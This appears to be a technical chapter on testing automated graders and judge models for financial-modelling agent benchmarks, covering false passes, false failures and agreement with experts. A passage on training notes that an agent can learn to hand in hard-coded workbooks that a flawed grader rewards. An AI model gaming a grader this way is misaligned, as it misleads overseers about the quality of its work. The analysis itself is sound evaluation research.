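Before a grader scores any agent's work, a designer can find many of its mistakes by running it on workbooks whose correct scores are already known.

### A test set for the small investment

Suppose the task asks for the NPV and for each year's revenue, EBITDA and free cash flow in nominal terms. The grader uses the capped rule with the same two input-change tests as before. Partial credit is still limited to half marks, but it now goes to whichever of the nine line-item values pass own-figure marking. The designer writes down what each test workbook should score, then runs the grader.

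| Test workbook | Score it should get | Score it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Reference workbook | 100% | 100% |
| C (another tax layout) | 100% | 100% |
| D (inflation-adjusted) with the nominal rows added | 100% | 100% |
| D without the nominal rows | below 100% | 100% |
| Correct except for the misplaced outlay | at most 50% | 50% |
| A (growth rate of 5%) | at most 50%, but more than B | 39% |
| B (two errors that nearly cancel) | less than A | 33% |
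| E (every number typed in) | 0% | 50% |
| Input file with no work done | 0% | 6% |

Three of the nine scores are wrong, and each reveals a flaw to fix in the grader. D gets full marks even though it lacks rows the task asked for, so the rule should require those rows as well as the NPV. E gets half marks because the grader never checks whether its line items change when an input changes. Krumdick and colleagues are stricter and reject any workbook that consists entirely of typed-in values before scoring it. The input file earns 6% because it already contains first-year revenue.

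An untouched file is a realistic submission. In BlueFin, Kundurthy and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the workbook and returned it unchanged on about 8% of the modification tasks.

B also helps check whether the input changes were well chosen. If the designer had instead set the growth rate to 5% and the discount rate to 12%, B would have passed both tests and scored 100%.

The set should also include harmless variations, such as costs entered as −600, an extra blank row or a row labelled "FCF". It also needs one planted error for every check, because a check that passes every workbook will still give the right result on correct ones.

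### False failures and false passes

A false failure is a correct item that the grader marks wrong, and a false pass is a wrong item that it marks right. Poeltl and colleagues call a false failure a "false positive" because their judge looks for violations, so it helps to check whether a paper uses that term for false failures or false passes.

In a benchmark, mistakes that affect every agent equally make the scores look closer together but leave the order alone. If the grader has a false-failure rate f and a false-pass rate g, an agent that gets a share s of the items right will score on average

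s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × g

The measured gap between two agents is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 − f − g. With the rates measured for the MBABench-2.0 judge on real attempts (1.82% and 11.1%), a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.7.

The ranking of agents can change if the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose one agent usually builds models like C, and the grader fails them for having no tax row. The benchmark will rank that agent below an equally good one that uses the reference layout.

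For pass-or-fail results, false passes matter most when good work is rare. If 5 workbooks out of 100 are correct and the grader passes 10% of the others, nine or ten incorrect workbooks pass alongside the five correct ones.

False passes are usually the greater danger in training, because training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the grader wrongly passes 2% of the failures, about half of the rewarded attempts are wrong. An agent that produces a workbook like E by chance can also learn to produce one every time, and then the false-pass rate measured before training no longer applies.

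Random false failures mostly slow training by withholding the reward from some successes, but systematic ones change what the agent learns. If the grader always fails inflation-adjusted models, the agent will stop building them, even though nothing is wrong with them.

### How false failures add up

Suppose a judge model grades the 23 cells of the small investment and wrongly fails 1.82% of correct cells. If its mistakes are independent, a perfect workbook passes all 23 checks with probability 0.9818²³, or 66%. Its expected partial score falls by only 1.82 points, to 98.18%. So the judge could be accurate enough for partial credit but not for an all-or-nothing score. In training, an all-or-nothing reward would miss about a third of the perfect workbooks, and a group of attempts at a hard task may contain only one.

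The mistakes may not be independent. A judge that picks the wrong row will probably fail all three years in that row. If mistakes always affected whole rows, there would be nine chances of a mistake instead of 23, and a perfect workbook would pass 85% of the time.

Allowing one failed check raises the 66% to 93%. But it would also pass a workbook with 22 correct cells and an NPV that is wrong because of a misplaced outlay, so the allowance can't apply to the NPV.

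MBABench-2.0's pass rule also allows no failures on the final answers. The table lists the failures it allows on the criteria that the judge grades. The last column is calculated from the binomial distribution with a false-failure rate of 1.82%.

| Importance of the criteria | Graded by the judge | Failures allowed | Chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
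| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

Multiplying the four chances gives the 94.6% chance of passing that Poeltl and colleagues report for a perfect workbook. The estimate assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent and equally common on every criterion. It also depends on a rate based on only about 17 false failures. Sampling error alone would allow a true rate from roughly 1.1% to 2.9%, and at 2.9% the chance of passing falls to 83%.

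The allowance also lets real faults through. A workbook with eight faults can pass even if the judge finds them all, as long as their spread across the four levels is within the limits. A workbook with two ultra important faults and no others should fail, but would still pass about 17% of the time because the judge misses some faults. Poeltl and colleagues chose a lenient rule deliberately, and describe the resulting pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

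### Comparing judges with experts

The rates for this judge come from the most detailed validation study. For each of the 109 criteria that the judge grades, Poeltl and colleagues adapted an expert solution into two examples, one that clearly met the criterion and one with a planted violation. The judge graded all 218 examples three times. Separately, experts graded 12 real attempts by four agents, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the judge's on 1,152 criteria.

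| | Controlled examples | Real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 654 | 1,152 |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| False failures | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| False passes | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Unsurprisingly, the judge did worse on real attempts, which contain borderline cases and unfamiliar layouts, than on the unambiguous planted violations. Testing only with planted errors would have underestimated false failures by a factor of about six. The real attempts are the better guide, though 12 workbooks is a small sample and verdicts on the same workbook are probably related.

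Many of the judge's mistakes seem to be random. On 90 other attempts, it gave the same verdict in all three runs for 90.0% of the criteria. Independent mistakes at the measured accuracy would give 89.7%, while repeated mistakes would make the three verdicts match almost every time. A majority vote of three runs should therefore help, though it triples the grading cost. On the controlled examples, it would have been right in 217 of 218 cases. If the mistakes are fully independent, voting would cut the false-failure rate from 1.82% to about 0.1%, and a perfect workbook would pass all 23 checks 98% of the time.

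For BlueFin, Kundurthy and colleagues compared three candidate judges with expert verdicts on 384 yes-or-no criteria. They chose GPT-5.4 because it had the highest macro-F1, at 0.839, compared with 0.805 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.803 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.826, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their summary presents this figure as a measure of the judge, but the main text appears to describe agreement among the experts.

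Macro-F1 measures accuracy on the "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two, so it can't distinguish a harsh judge from a lenient one. If experts considered half of the 384 criteria met, a score of 0.839 could mean that the judge wrongly failed 16% of the met criteria and wrongly passed 16% of the unmet ones, or that it wrongly failed 31% of the met criteria and wrongly passed none.

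Kundurthy and colleagues also checked whether higher-scoring outputs were more useful. Two former finance professionals looked at outputs for the public tasks and decided whether each would substantially help them or need significant rework. They judged 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's outputs helpful, the highest share of any model, and none of Grok 4.20's, the lowest. Ranking the models by this share gave an order close to their ranking by score, although there were only eight public tasks of this kind.

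The two judges in BigFinanceBench agreed far more on final answers than on intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.952 to 0.973 on whether the final answer was right. A final answer is one number with a stated rounding rule, while a rubric criterion may require the judge to find a step in a long record of work. A designer who needs a judge for line items should therefore test it on line items, since good results on the NPV may not carry over.

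High agreement between two models doesn't show that either is right, because both may miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues inspected samples by hand for systematic mistakes but didn't publish an error rate measured against experts.

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a detailed rubric helps an AI judge agree with human graders. Human graders scored the workbooks for 10 of the 25 FrontierFinance tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them with and without the rubric. The correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.204 without the rubric and 0.627 with it. Someone with no financial expertise wrote the instructions for the version without a rubric, so better general instructions might have narrowed the difference. The sample is also small, and if the comparison used the 20 AI-built workbooks, the true correlation with the rubric could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25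 to 0.84.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low overall. Even with the rubric, the judge consistently scored AI-built workbooks higher than the human graders did. GPT-5.4 averaged 87.5% from the judge across all 25 tasks and 70.9% from human graders on the 10 they scored. For Claude Opus 4.6, the averages were 83.0% and 61.8%. The task sets differ, but gaps of 17 and 21 points suggest that this judge, like the one in MBABench-2.0, is too lenient more often than too harsh.

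A judge may also favour work by its own model. Krumdick and colleagues saw evidence of this when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own work, and left that model out of one analysis. Poeltl and colleagues looked for the same bias by grading 303 attempts with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. An agent using Fable 5.1 trailed one using GPT-6 Astra by 11.28 points with Sol as judge and by 11.58 with Fable, so Fable showed no sign of favouring itself. Overall, Fable was 1.91 points stricter than Sol.

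### False failures on valid alternatives

None of the four benchmarks reports a separate false-failure rate for correct models that, like C and D, differ from the reference. The clean examples in MBABench-2.0 are adapted expert solutions, so they provide little evidence of how the grader handles unusual layouts. The 12 real attempts probably include some unusual layouts, but the 1.82% figure combines every kind of false failure. The lack of a separate rate matters less for MBABench-2.0 than it would elsewhere, because a program reads the final answers from designated cells whatever the layout.

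Kundurthy and colleagues noticed the problem in early trials, when they dropped the rubric section on structure, but they don't report how often it occurred. They also instruct the judge to mark a criterion as not met if it can't find the expected structure. This would probably lead the judge to fail C on any criterion about the tax row, even though the rubric is meant to accept any valid method. A majority vote wouldn't help, since the same instruction would apply on every run.

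To measure this rate, a designer can ask several modellers to build the model without seeing the reference, have an expert confirm that each result is correct, and then run the grader on them. The number of workbooks matters more than the number of checks, because a single cause can fail many checks in one workbook, as it does for nine of the ten required values in D. If 29 independently built correct workbooks all get full marks, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of such workbooks would be marked down.

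That would take a few hours for the small investment and about 260 hours for DayMonthYear, where each build takes about nine hours. A benchmark with many long tasks would have to pool a few alternative builds from each task. Pooling gives an average rate but could miss a single task whose checks fit only the reference.
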